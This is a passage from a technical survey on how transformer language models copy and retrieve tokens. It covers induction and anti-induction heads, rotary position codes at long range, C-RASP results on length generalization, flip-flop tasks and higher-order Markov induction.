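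The byte-level test is the best evidence for the bottleneck. The models read single bytes, so the vocabulary has 257 entries, fewer than the 576 hidden dimensions, and the output layer passes back the whole signal. If the pointer mainly compensates for a bottleneck, it should not help in this test. The pointer was still active, with an average λ of 0.11, but it did not reduce the loss, which was 0.692 nats per byte with it and 0.691 without. However, bytes differ from words in other ways that may also explain this result. A single byte recurs constantly and is a weak predictor of what follows, and 2,048 bytes cover only about 500 tokens of text.

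In Murugan's main experiment, halving the number of directions in the return signal while computing the model's predictions as usual raised the loss by 0.06 nats. Halving the rank of the output layer, which also restricts the predictions, raised it by 0.18. This weakens the evidence from an experiment in the March paper, where models with lower-rank output layers learned up to 16 times more slowly, because much of that slowdown could have come from the restricted predictions. Murugan also points out that the part of the gradient that never reaches the hidden layers still trains the output layer. Removing it from that layer's updates raised the loss by 0.63 nats. These results are a reason to doubt the bottleneck's importance, but they can't settle it for models hundreds of times larger, because Murugan's largest model had only 2.26 million parameters.

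These tests used ordinary text or a single repeated symbol, and none measured copying across a gap. The output layer is the same whether a match is 64 or 1,024 tokens back, so the bottleneck alone does not explain why the loss rises with distance. The weakened signal may be enough to teach the heads short-range copying, which is easier, but not long-range copying. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

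### Position codes and the previous-token head

Distance affects a transformer more directly through its position codes. A previous-token head must attend one position back whatever the tokens are, a pattern Fittschen and colleagues describe as purely position-dependent. If the position codes make that pattern hard to learn, the induction head lacks the previous-token information it matches against.

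The clearest theoretical result concerns absolute codes, which add a separate vector for each position: one for position 1, another for position 2, and so on. A head must then learn each link separately, such as "from 200, attend to 199". Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, build on a theorem by Bietti and colleagues about a two-layer transformer after one step of training. The model learns from sequences in which certain trigger tokens always have the same successor. The strength of the link from position t to position t − 1 is approximately

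strength(t) ∝ (1/t) · [P(first trigger at t − 1) · (1 − 1/t) + a small term].

The link weakens as t grows for two reasons. An untrained head spreads its attention evenly over t positions, so each position gets only 1/t of the credit. The first trigger also rarely appears late in a sequence, which leaves few examples for the later links.

Relative codes mark how far back a token is, so the model needs only one link, "attend one back", and examples from all positions strengthen it. Wang and Sato proved that its strength doesn't depend on t, then trained both kinds of model on sequences of 256 tokens. The model with relative codes learned over 90 percent of the desired links, while the one with absolute codes failed to learn most of those beyond position 128. If a trigger first appeared in the second half of a sequence, the absolute-code model could miss it even when the sequence was no longer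 than those in training.

This resembles the Cornell result but can't explain it, because Godey and Artzi's models use rotary codes, which are relative. Wang and Sato's relative code is a simpler kind, and with it the mechanism fails on unfamiliar tokens because the link attaches to tokens seen in training.

### Rotary codes at long range

Rotary codes, usually called RoPE, are standard in current open models. They split each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The attention score then depends on the content of the two tokens and the distance m between them:

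score(m) = Σ A(n) · cos(m · ω(n) + φ(n)), with the sum over all pairs n.

The content sets the sizes A(n) and offsets φ(n), while the speeds ω(n) are fixed. In the original design, the speeds range from about 0.0001 to 1 radian per token.

Fast rotations help a head attend to a neighbouring token. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, found that a previous-token head in Gemma 7B relies on the fastest-rotating pairs. Before rotation, the keys at all positions are almost the same and the query is offset by one step, so query and key line up only at the preceding token. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, found the same design in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, where fast and medium rotations add up to a peak at a fixed distance. The pattern persisted on random prompts.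 A broken previous-token head is therefore an unlikely cause of the Cornell failure, because random tokens don't disturb such heads and their target is one position back however wide the gap.

The induction head's own match is more vulnerable to distance. At a gap of 1,024, its target lies 1,023 positions back, where the fastest pairs have made about 163 full turns and contribute little more than noise. The slowest have turned by less than 10 degrees, so they can still be used to compare content. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) provides causal evidence that long-range recall depends on these slow pairs. Retrieval heads copy a requested fact from far back in a text and need not be induction heads. When Bayram zeroed the 32 slowest of the 128 dimensions in these heads, recall of a hidden passphrase fell from 100 to 18 percent, while removing 32 random dimensions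 left it at 98 percent. The result extends earlier work by Chiang and Yogatama, who argue in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* that wide rotations leave some dimensions with little use.

Over a large enough gap, even the slow pairs rotate too far. *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the context grows, the chance that a change of position reverses a head's preference between two keys approaches one half. Slowing all the rotations preserves the comparison of content but makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) finds the same trade-off between reach and resolution.

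Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, measured both weaknesses across 49 long-context task settings. Reasoning tasks suffered mostly from reversed preferences, and retrieval tasks from insensitivity to a shift of one position. The textbook induction head should be fairly safe from this insensitivity, because the key at B already records that A came before. The kind of head found in GPT-2 would be more vulnerable, because it retrieves the position of the earlier A and then moves one step forward. Strengthening or weakening the fast rotations without retraining raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 25 in Llama-3.1-8B, so some of the damage is avoidable.

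These theorems describe the limit of very long contexts, and 1,024 tokens is short by comparison, so a trained head could still depend too much on the faster pairs. In the Cornell long-context tests, Godey and Artzi ran their full-attention and hybrid models with YaRN, a method that slows some of the rotations so that a model can handle longer contexts, but they don't specify whether they also used it in the copying test. This matters because Wu and colleagues warn that such rescaling can make it harder to fetch the token beside a match.

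### Distance alone is not enough

Another test of the same models rules out an inability to reach back 1,000 tokens as the explanation. Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit number in repetitive English filler and asked for it at the end. With YaRN switched on, the ordinary full-attention model found the number nearly every time, at all depths in contexts of up to 4,096 tokens. Some of the difference between the two tests must come from the text used. The answer in this one consisted of digits, which are common in training text, and the question repeated several words that appeared next to the number.

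Longer matches do help. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that in ordinary prose, a position after a two-token match draws more than twice as much attention as one after a one-token match, and that this hardly changes when the match is at least 65 tokens back. But the match also grows with every token in the random copying test, so the repeated words in the question can't fully explain why the model succeeds with the hidden number.

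Competition for attention is also too weak to explain the result. With the same lead of 8 as in the earlier example, the correct position would still get 59 percent of the attention among 2,048 tokens. Copying would get worse, but not worse than a uniform guess.

The bottleneck account fits the difference in material fairly well, since digits are frequent enough for the model to learn them thoroughly, whereas most tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary are rare. It also predicts the byte-level result, which the positional account doesn't address. The positional account better explains why the loss rises with the gap at all, and it offers another reason for the pointer's success. The pointer doesn't rotate its queries and keys, so it compares content in the same way at any distance. Godey and Artzi therefore gave the model both a new route for the training signal and attention without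 rotary codes when they added the pointer. Testing a pointer with rotary codes would separate the two effects.

Beyond the training length, the evidence for position codes is much stronger. The sliding-window model with a pointer found the hidden number 99 percent of the time on average, in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. Its attention layers never compare tokens more than 255 positions apart, so their rotations stay within the range seen in training. Both full-attention models, with and without the pointer, failed completely from 16,000 tokens on. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) attributes this kind of breakdown to rotations that disrupt the separation between queries and keys that lets heads direct their attention to a placeholder token when they have nothing to retrieve.

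Position codes don't explain everything at shorter range, though. On real documents, all the ordinary models predicted less well after about 1,000 tokens, including the sliding-window model, whose heads never have to handle a large rotation. The versions with pointers kept improving on the same documents, so the decline wasn't simply due to later pages being harder.

The largest model in these experiments has 1.7 billion parameters, so copying may fail at a different gap in larger models. In the five-episode test described earlier, transformers with 7 to 9 billion parameters usually ranked the correct target first, even though the earliest episodes were about 800 random tokens back. Those models only had to predict one token after a two-token cue, and they had trained on far more text, but the result suggests that a gap of around 1,000 tokens is not a fixed limit for induction.

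## Retrieval and copying when the repeated token is ambiguous

In the copying test with the growing gap, nearly every match was unambiguous. When matches are ambiguous, an induction head can fail over much shorter distances. If the letter "a" appears twice in a list, followed by a different letter each time, the textbook head blends the two successors and cannot use only the first "a" or only the last. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested language models on tasks that require such a choice and compared the results with a theory of which tasks a transformer can learn to do on inputs of any length.

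### Ten tasks on one string

In the six retrieval tasks, the model sees a string and a query symbol and must output the symbol to the right or left of the query in the string. The query occurs either once or several times. If it occurs several times, the task specifies the first or last occurrence. In the four copying tasks, the model must output the whole string, forward or backward, and the string either contains repeated symbols or doesn't. The string k a p b a t illustrates all ten tasks, with only its first four letters used for tasks that rule out repeats.

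| Task | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right of a unique query | k a p b a t, query p | b |
| Left of a unique query | k a p b a t, query p | a |
| Right of the first occurrence | k a p b a t, query a | p |
| Left of the first occurrence | k a p b a t, query a | k |
| Right of the last occurrence | k a p b a t, query a | t |
| Left of the last occurrence | k a p b a t, query a | b |
| Forward copy, no repeats | k a p b | k a p b |
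| Backward copy, no repeats | k a p b | b p a k |
| Forward copy, repeats | k a p b a t | k a p b a t |
| Backward copy, repeats | k a p b a t | t a b p a k |

An induction head can do the first task, and it can copy a string forward if no symbol repeats. The leftward tasks need a different head, which Veitsman and colleagues call an anti-induction head. It attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token, where a previous-token head has already recorded which token came before, and copies that record. With the query p, it attends to the p in the string, where the residual stream holds "p, preceded by a", and outputs a. The self-finding heads mentioned earlier attend to the same place, so a head that repeats a token differs from one that steps backward only in its output.

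### A language for what transformers can learn

The theory uses a small programming language called C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes it as the standard formalism for studying what transformers of this kind can do. At every position in a string, a program evaluates true-or-false statements and computes counts. The simplest statement is "the symbol here is a". Programs can combine statements with "and" and "not", and add, subtract and compare counts. Counting the positions so far at which some statement is true is the only operation that brings in information from elsewhere in the string.

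Veitsman and colleagues use a version called C-RASP[pos], which adds limited information about position. A count can cover only positions at a fixed short distance, such as the one just before, and a statement can depend on a repeating pattern, such as whether a position is odd or even. Their program for finding the symbol to the right of a unique query has three steps:

1. At each position, record which symbol stands just before it.
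2. For every pair of symbols, record whether the pair has occurred in the string so far.
3. If the current symbol is p and the pair "p b" has occurred, predict b.

This is the induction circuit written as code, with the previous-token head as step 1. To find the symbol to the left of p, step 3 looks for a pair that ends in p.

A theorem in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides the link to learning. It concerns a series of transformers with context windows of growing length n. Each transformer performs the task perfectly on all inputs up to length n/2 and is close to the simplest that can, where the measure of complexity penalises depth, numerical precision and large weights, among other things. If the task has a C-RASP[pos] program, then from some n onward every transformer in the series is also correct on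 inputs of length between n/2 and n. The proof works because a limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails at some length, and long enough training inputs rule it out.

The theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be, and it assumes a perfect fit to all of them, which ordinary training can't ensure. It also doesn't prove that models must fail at longer lengths on tasks without a program; the evidence for that is experimental. Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs up to length 50 and tested them up to length 150. The tasks included 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize. The models generalized on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found programs, and failed on the four for which they had proved that none exists.

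### Why "first" has a program and "last" has none

Finding the first occurrence takes one extra step. At each position, the program uses only the sequence up to that point to count how often the symbol there has appeared, and marks the position if the count is one. It then considers only pairs that begin at a marked position.

Whether an occurrence is the last depends on what comes later. At the position of each a, a program can compute the rank of that a (first, second, third). At the end of the string, it can compute the total number of a's. The last a is the one whose rank equals the total. But the counting operation carries only true-or-false statements forward, not numbers, so the program can't compare an earlier rank with the total. It could carry the statement "this is at least the fifth a", but no fixed list of such statements works for every possible number of a's.

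The formal proof is a reduction that uses strings made of a, b and a filler symbol e. A C-RASP[pos] program that solved the last-occurrence task could determine whether the most recent non-filler letter was a or b. By applying that check at every b, it could detect two b's with only filler between them, which Huang and colleagues had already proved no C-RASP[pos] program can do.

Copying with repeated symbols fails for another reason. Suppose one person holds the first half of the input and another must produce the second half. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any task with a program, the first person needs to send only a fixed multiple of log N bits, where N is the length of each half. That is roughly enough to send a fixed set of counts. A random string of 1,000 binary symbols contains 1,000 bits of information, while a count up to 1,000 takes about ten, so a fixed set of counts cannot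 encode a random string once it is long enough.

The argument doesn't apply to strings without repeats. But with a fixed alphabet, such strings can't be longer than the number of symbols in the alphabet, so the guarantee for copying them at any length only covers lengths up to that limit. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning* describes related guarantees, for C-RASP and an extension called C\*-RASP, in which both the vocabulary and the length can grow during training.

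Six of the ten tasks have C-RASP programs: retrieval with a unique query, retrieval from the first occurrence, and copying without repeats, each in both directions. Direction never affects whether a program exists. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) has since identified exactly which regular languages have C-RASP programs and given an efficient procedure for deciding any given case. Remembering which of two symbols came last, the core of the last-occurrence task, has no C-RASP program.

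### Pretrained models favour the right

Veitsman and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (7B and 32B) on the tasks. The strings had 10 to 50 letters and digits. Each prompt contained a few solved examples, and the retrieval prompts came in 20 versions, from bare examples to a mathematical definition with a worked solution.

Every model was more accurate on the rightward or forward version of each task than on the leftward or backward one. Leftward accuracy was higher in the larger and instruction-tuned models, but a clear gap remained. The gap also appeared when prompts contained only examples, so words such as "left" and "right" in the instructions can't explain it. The theory predicts no difference between directions, so the likely cause is pretraining, where models constantly have to predict what comes next but seldom have to recall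 what came before.

On repeated symbols, the models' performance did not match the theory. They did poorly at retrieving from the first occurrence, although a program exists for that task, and almost perfectly at copying strings with repeats forward, for which there is no program. Neither result refutes the theorem, which concerns what a transformer would learn if trained on the task, and a model can handle 50 symbols without having a method that works at every length. Retrieval accuracy also varied a lot with the wording of the prompt, while copying accuracy hardly did, so some of the retrieval errors may come from misunderstanding which task to do.

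In forward copying, the next symbol to copy is always the same distance back, so a head can avoid ambiguity by following position and ignoring content. Retrieval doesn't allow this. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) compared copying by position with copying by content in small models. A model trained on text with little repetition did much worse when the test text was more repetitive, as we would expect from an induction head. In backward copying, the distance to the next symbol grows by two at every step, so a head can't use a fixed offset. This could explain part of the gap between forward and backward copying, in addition to any difference in the strength of the heads.

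A more practical test used lists of 10 to 25 software changes, or commits, like those kept by Git, with the newest first. A model had to repeat the list in the same order to undo the changes, and in reverse order to apply them to another version of the software. The Llama models were almost perfect at the first task and worse at the second. Veitsman and colleagues left out the Qwen models because they got at most about 10 percent right even with five entries. The reversal task is only loosely related to anti-induction, because the model still copies each line forward and must find the start of the line above, not the token to the left.

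### Where copying goes wrong

Strings of 50 symbols may be too short to expose copying errors, so Veitsman and colleagues also had the models copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens. They built the paragraphs from Lorem Ipsum, a mock-Latin placeholder text, then shuffled and duplicated words and repeated some sentences up to four times. To check the prompts, they first had the models copy passages of the same length from recent research papers, and even the smaller models made no mistakes.

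Aligning each copy with its original showed that almost every error began at an ambiguous token, meaning one with more than one successor in the paragraph. In one example, the original has a full stop after "tempora magnam", but the model wrote "tempora magnam velit neque" and went on to repeat the rest of an earlier stretch. "Velit" had followed "magnam" earlier in the paragraph, so the model seems to have jumped from one occurrence of "magnam" to another and carried on copying from there, as an induction head would.

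A paragraph had about 72 to 75 distinct tokens, about 32 of them ambiguous. If errors began at random among the distinct tokens, a little under half would begin at ambiguous ones. This baseline is too low if ambiguous tokens occur more often than the others, and a token must occur at least twice to be ambiguous. Many of the unambiguous tokens are probably also mid-word fragments, which a model can complete from its knowledge of Lorem Ipsum. Both points weaken the contrast between ambiguous and unambiguous tokens, but they probably don't fully explain why almost no errors began at unambiguous ones.

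The perfect copies of research papers show that one-token ambiguity isn't enough to cause an error. Words such as "the" have many successors in any English passage, but the words before them usually determine which one comes next. Whole sentences recur in the Lorem Ipsum paragraphs, so even a match of several tokens may be ambiguous. The experiment shows where errors start but doesn't measure how often they occur, because Veitsman and colleagues analysed the nature of the mistakes and kept only copies of roughly the right length.

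### Fine-tuning removes one weakness and leaves the other

Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model separately on each task to distinguish the effects of pretraining from those of the architecture. Training inputs had up to 100 symbols and test inputs had 101 to 200. In the copying tasks, these lengths included both the string and its copy.

GPT-2 uses absolute position codes, so the codes for positions beyond 100 would normally get no training on the task. This alone can make a model fail on longer inputs. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), a small model with absolute codes learned to output the token three places back on sequences of up to 16 tokens. At length 48 its accuracy was 0.37, while a model with rotary codes still scored 1.00. Veitsman and colleagues avoided the problem by starting each training example at a random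 position, so that all the position codes were trained.

The model learned all ten tasks within the training range. On longer inputs, it stayed perfect on the six tasks with programs but lost accuracy on the four without. The difference between left and right largely disappeared. In the retrieval tests, every occurrence of the query was in the first half of the string, which made the distances longer than usual. The longer distances can't fully explain the failures on the last occurrence, because the model handled the first occurrence perfectly under the same conditions.

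Other copying results agree. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) found that small transformers generalize to longer strings when all tokens are unique, but generalize poorly when tokens repeat. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) fine-tuned several pretrained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens. The models' accuracy stayed close to 100 percent on short strings and dropped abruptly beyond a length that varied by model.

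The theorem covers only models with absolute position codes or none, whereas Llama and Qwen use rotary codes. Veitsman and colleagues therefore trained small transformers of both kinds from scratch, and the retrieval results matched the theory in both. The results for copying without repeats were less clear. The rotary models didn't generalize perfectly when trained directly on copying, and the reported success comes from applying a retrieval model repeatedly, one symbol at a time. This shows that a rotary transformer can do the task at longer lengths, but not that training on copying will produce one that can.

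Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, report a result against the theory. Their task is to give the symbol that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one, which is essentially retrieval to the right of the last occurrence. They prove that no C-RASP program can do this. Yet small transformers trained on strings of up to 32 symbols succeeded at 256 in 5 of the 27 combinations of model size and position code they tried. All 5 used relative position codes.

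Two differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. Altabaa and colleagues counted a task as solved if one of five training runs scored above 90 percent at every length, after correction for guessing, while Veitsman and colleagues looked for 100 percent. The tests also differ in how far back the right answer lies. In a random string over eight equally likely symbols, the most recent occurrence lies within the last 32 positions almost 99 percent of the time, however long the string is. A model could pass on such strings by ignoring everything further back than its training length. It would fail the GPT-2 test, where the last occurrence was always at least half the string away. Still, Altabaa and colleagues' result shows that the lack of a C-RASP program doesn't rule out useful generalization, especially with relative position codes.

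### Flip-flops and the most recent write

The difficulty of retrieving the last occurrence was known before the C-RASP results. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) introduced a minimal version of the task. A sequence consists of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" (w) stores its bit, "ignore" (i) has no effect, and "read" (r) must be followed by the bit from the most recent write, so the next symbol after w 0 i 1 i 0 r must be 0.

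Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 512 symbols in which 80 percent of the instructions were "ignore". The main model had 19 million parameters and six layers. It could score perfectly on new sequences of the same kind, but made occasional errors, which they call attention glitches, when the share of "ignore" rose to 98 percent or fell to 10 percent. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running state from one symbol to the next, made no errors in any of 100 training runs, with a twentieth of the training data. An LSTM can overwrite the stored bit, so it never has to select among earlier writes.

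The two kinds of test sequence are hard for different reasons. A training sequence contains about 26 writes. At 98 percent "ignore" there are only three or four, so the last write is often hundreds of symbols back. At 10 percent there are about 115, so the last write is usually close, but the model has to distinguish it from many others. These errors don't depend on greater length, which the C-RASP theorem addresses, because the test sequences are no longer than the training sequences. The model also attends to the wrong write more often than the error rate suggests, because an older write holds the correct bit half the time.

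A simple calculation shows why one attention head struggles with both cases. Suppose that a head scores every write equally and subtracts an amount δ for each symbol of distance. If writes stand two symbols apart, the latest outweighs all the older ones together only when

e^(−2δ) + e^(−4δ) + e^(−6δ) + … < 1, which requires δ > ½ · ln 2 ≈ 0.35.

With the same δ, a write 400 symbols back loses 0.35 · 400 ≈ 139 points relative to the nearest symbols. The head must therefore score writes at least 139 points above everything else, up from 8 in the earlier attention examples. A smaller δ would help with distant writes but make nearby writes harder to tell apart. Trained models have several layers and needn't use such a simple rule, but Liu and colleagues identify the same two dangers, that attention spreads too thinly or settles firmly on the wrong write.

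They trained 10,625 transformers to look for a remedy. Penalising diffuse attention reduced errors on the sparse sequences by about a factor of ten in the best cases. Adding both kinds of rare sequence to the training data worked best, and 6 of the 25 models trained this way made no detectable errors. The architecture can therefore represent a solution that works at this length, but training rarely produces it without examples of the difficult cases.

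### Testing the two circuits separately

Veitsman and colleagues also tested whether induction and anti-induction heads cause the difference between forward and backward copying. Both circuits rely on the previous-token head's record, but an induction head uses it in the keys and an anti-induction head uses it in the values, so the researchers could disable each circuit separately. They ran the model with the record blocked and saved the resulting keys and values. They then inserted either the altered keys or the altered values into a normal run, only at the connections that the circuit being disabled would use.

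Removing the record from the keys severely damaged forward copying but barely affected backward copying, and removing it from the values did the reverse. In the fine-tuned models, accuracy on the affected task fell to zero. These removals are better evidence than the ablations in the 500-word list experiment, because they don't require choosing a set of heads by score or disabling everything else those heads do. Fine-tuning on forward copying also strengthened the induction heads, and fine-tuning on backward copying the anti-induction heads, which fits the view that pretraining had left the anti-induction heads weaker.

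These tests used short strings of letters without repeats. They explain the preference for the right but not the failures on ambiguous queries. Nobody has traced those failures to particular heads in the same way.

Attention patterns alone are a less reliable guide. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) scores anti-induction by how much a head attends to the earlier copy of the current token. *HeadMem* (2026) identified heads in several models that look up the words of a question in a long text. In Llama, these heads gave 9 percent of their attention to the position right after a match. In Qwen2.5, they gave 7 percent to the matching token itself, compared with 0.3 percent for other heads. By the 2025 paper's measure, Qwen2.5 should therefore have strong anti-induction heads. Yet the Qwen2.5 models that Veitsman and colleagues tested were better at retrieving the token to the right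 of a match than the one to the left. A head that attends to the match may be copying that token or something else about its context, not the token before it.

### Which repetition a head follows

Real induction heads differ in how they divide their attention among matches. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and compared induction heads in the same layer. One attended mostly to the latest repetition, one to the first, and one to all of them about equally. A fourth also attended to all the repetitions but spread its attention over the neighbouring tokens.

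A model with such heads has the components for both the first-occurrence and the last-occurrence task. To use them, it would have to weight the heads according to the instructions, and the poor retrieval results suggest that pretrained models don't do this reliably. The heads' preferences may have little effect on predictions in ordinary repeated text. When a phrase recurs word for word, the same token follows every earlier occurrence, so training doesn't push the heads to agree.

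Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the third repetition. Two of the heads almost stopped attending to it, so they were responding to more than a match on the current token. The study covers one small model and reports only attention patterns, without testing how each head affects the output.

### Keeping track of the latest value

Larger models have trouble with a more natural form of the last-occurrence task. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Braque" and later "visual art: Pollock", and asked for the latest value in each. The models ranged from one with 0.6 billion parameters to the leading commercial systems of the time. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of updates per category doubled, over a range from 3 to 400. Most wrong answers were earlier values from the same category.

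Accuracy fell as Wang and Sun increased the number of competing values, even when they held the text length constant. It declined more slowly in larger models, while the size of the context window made no significant difference. Marking the old values as outdated hardly helped. When the updates were grouped by category, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain load and then collapsed, so the order of the updates matters as well as their number.

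Reasoning can help on short strings. Altabaa and colleagues asked five pretrained models to find what followed the most recent occurrence. At 128 symbols, none of them solved the task without written reasoning, but GPT-5 did with reasoning enabled. A model that writes out intermediate steps can list the occurrences and pick the last, so it doesn't have to choose in one pass through its attention heads.

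In all 39 models tested in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), old values interfered with recall of new ones more than the reverse. When models got the latest value wrong, their answers tended to come from the start of the sequence. Induction heads that follow the first repetition, like the one in Qwen2.5-1.5B, would produce such errors, but so would a general bias towards early tokens. The study proposes ablating attention heads as a next step, which could help distinguish these explanations.

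## Sequences that depend on several earlier tokens or on a hidden state

In the sequence 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, each symbol is the exclusive-or of the two before it: 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. The next symbol is therefore 0. A head that matches only the last symbol finds five earlier 1s, three followed by 1 and two by 0, so it favours 1, which is wrong. Over a longer stretch, the split approaches even. Copying the symbol that followed the first or the most recent of those 1s also gives 1. Matching the last two symbols gives the correct answer, because 1 1 has occurred twice before and was followed by 0 both times.

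This sequence repeats every three symbols, which makes it easier than exclusive-or usually is. Suppose each new symbol has a one in ten chance of being flipped. All four pairs of symbols are then equally common, and each symbol is followed by a 0 exactly half the time. A predictor that uses only the last symbol can't get its loss below 0.69 nats, while one that uses the last two is right 90 percent of the time and has a loss of 0.33. Adding separate contributions from the two symbols wouldn't work, because neither symbol alone helps predict the next one. The rule is therefore non-linear in the mathematical sense as well as in the looser sense used here for induction heads.

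### Matching on a longer context

The noisy sequence is a Markov chain of order 2. For a chain of order k, the bigram count from the basic head becomes

estimated probability of b = (times b followed the last k symbols) / (times anything followed the last k symbols).

*Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) calls the head that would compute this a kth-order induction head, which attends most to positions whose k preceding tokens match the last k tokens of the sequence. The heads that Redwood Research measured in small language models already do some of this, since part of their benefit came from matches on the last two tokens.

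A longer match is less ambiguous but rarer. Ten symbols can form 10,000 contexts of length four, so a sequence of 1,000 symbols leaves out most of them. A good predictor should match only on the tokens that the next one depends on, which may not be the most recent.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, analyse a two-layer transformer that learns which tokens to match. Their generalized induction head has three parts:

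1. The heads in the first attention layer each copy the token at one fixed distance, such as one, two or three positions back.
2. A feed-forward network (the MLP) selects some of these copies and combines them into a single feature. Two features match only if all the selected tokens agree.
3. The second attention layer compares the feature at the end of the sequence with those at earlier positions, and averages the tokens that stand where the features match.

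The feed-forward network makes its selection by a compromise between information and rarity. For a set S of positions, call the tokens at those positions a pattern. The network settles on the set with the highest value of

score(S) = average of [(Σ P(b | pattern)² / P(b) − 1) · P(pattern)], with the sum over all next tokens b.

The first factor is large when the pattern strongly predicts the next token, and the second is small when the pattern is rare. For the noisy exclusive-or sequence, the last symbol alone scores 0 and the last two together score 0.16. The symbol three back scores 0.20 because the sequence still tends to repeat every three symbols. A network that followed this criterion would therefore match on that one symbol and predict correctly 82 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent under the true rule. The criterion doesn't always recover the true set, but Chen and colleagues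 identify conditions under which it does.

They also prove that training leads to this circuit if the feed-forward network is trained first, then the first attention layer, then the second, and each head starts with a slight preference for its own distance. In their experiments, training everything at once gave similar results. The relevant distances are the same in every sequence, so the network can learn them once. The problem is harder when the distance to a relevant token is unknown.

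Wang, E and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Transformers Get Rich* that a transformer can implement the basic rule with one head per layer and no feed-forward network. Matching on several tokens takes more heads in the first layer, roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. The feed-forward network becomes useful when a match need not be exact, for instance when a synonym should count. It then computes how similar two stretches of text are, whereas the feed-forward network in Chen and colleagues' model selects the tokens to compare.

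### How many layers and heads it takes

Both constructions give the first layer about one head for each token to be matched. Earlier experiments, including those of Edelman and colleagues, had suggested that shallow transformers need this many heads, and that a two-layer model with one head per layer can't improve on bigram counts. But when Rajaraman and colleagues trained such models for longer, the two-layer model learned chains of order 4. With three layers, it learned chains of order 8, the highest they tried.

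These results seem to conflict with a lower bound in the same paper. It concerns attention-only models, which have no feed-forward networks and no layer normalization (a step that rescales each vector to a standard length). In such a model, each early layer can double the stretch of past tokens on record at a position, from one to two, then four, then eight. A last layer does the matching. By this count, 1 + log₂(k + 1) layers, rounded up, are enough for order k. The paper's theorem gives one layer fewer, but that would contradict its own lower bound at orders 6 and 7. According to the lower bound, a model with one head per layer can't form a kth-order induction head unless it has more than

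1 + log₂(k − 2) layers.

Two layers are therefore too few for order 4 and above, and three are too few for order 6 and above. The trained models reached orders 4 and 8, but they were complete transformers, to which the bound doesn't apply. The bound also assumes that attention in all layers before the last depends only on position. Rajaraman and colleagues saw this attention pattern clearly in models trained on order 1 and less clearly at higher orders. So there may be more than one reason why the bound didn't limit the trained models.

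The paper does show one way the non-linear parts could help. Instead of k heads copying k tokens, a single head can blend the tokens with different weights, which preserves their order. In the exclusive-or sequence, for example, the older symbol of each pair can have a weight of 2 and the newer one a weight of 1. Each pair then has its own code, made up of the total weight of its zeros followed by the total weight of its ones, so 1 0 becomes (1, 2) and 1 1 becomes (0, 3).

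Attention compares two codes by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products, which can favor the wrong match. If the sequence ends in 1 0, an earlier 1 0 scores 1 · 1 + 2 · 2 = 5, but an earlier 1 1 scores 1 · 0 + 2 · 3 = 6. The head would attend to the wrong pair and predict 0 instead of 1. Layer normalization fixes this by giving every code the same length, so the correct match scores 1 and the wrong one 0.89. Rajaraman and colleagues use this method to build a three-layer transformer, with one head per layer, that handles any order k. Higher orders need greater numerical precision, however, because the weights in the blend grow exponentially with k.

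Their construction uses one layer to encode the k tokens ending at each position and another to encode the k tokens before it. The first code is the query and the second is the key. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) later showed that two layers are enough, still with one head each. The first head encodes only the k preceding tokens. The feed-forward network then produces the other code, without a second head, by removing the oldest token and adding the current one. A single layer would again have to be impractically large.

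A theorem about what a transformer can represent doesn't guarantee that training will find it. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves only for order 1 that a simplified model learns the circuit. In the paper's experiments, however, a two-layer model was trained on chains of order 3, and its first head attended to exactly the three preceding tokens, with more weight on the older ones, as in the construction. On current evidence, a shallow transformer can handle dependence on several recent tokens, although the textbook induction head can't. Finding enough earlier matches is probably harder, because the number of contexts grows exponentially with the order.

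### Memorizing the rules or inferring them

In those experiments, every sequence had new transition probabilities, so the models could not memorize them. Real training data contain a limited number of processes, which a model can memorize. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied this case in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They drew K tables of transition probabilities for chains of order 1 over ten symbols, trained two-layer transformers only on sequences from those K chains, and tested them on both those chains and new ones.

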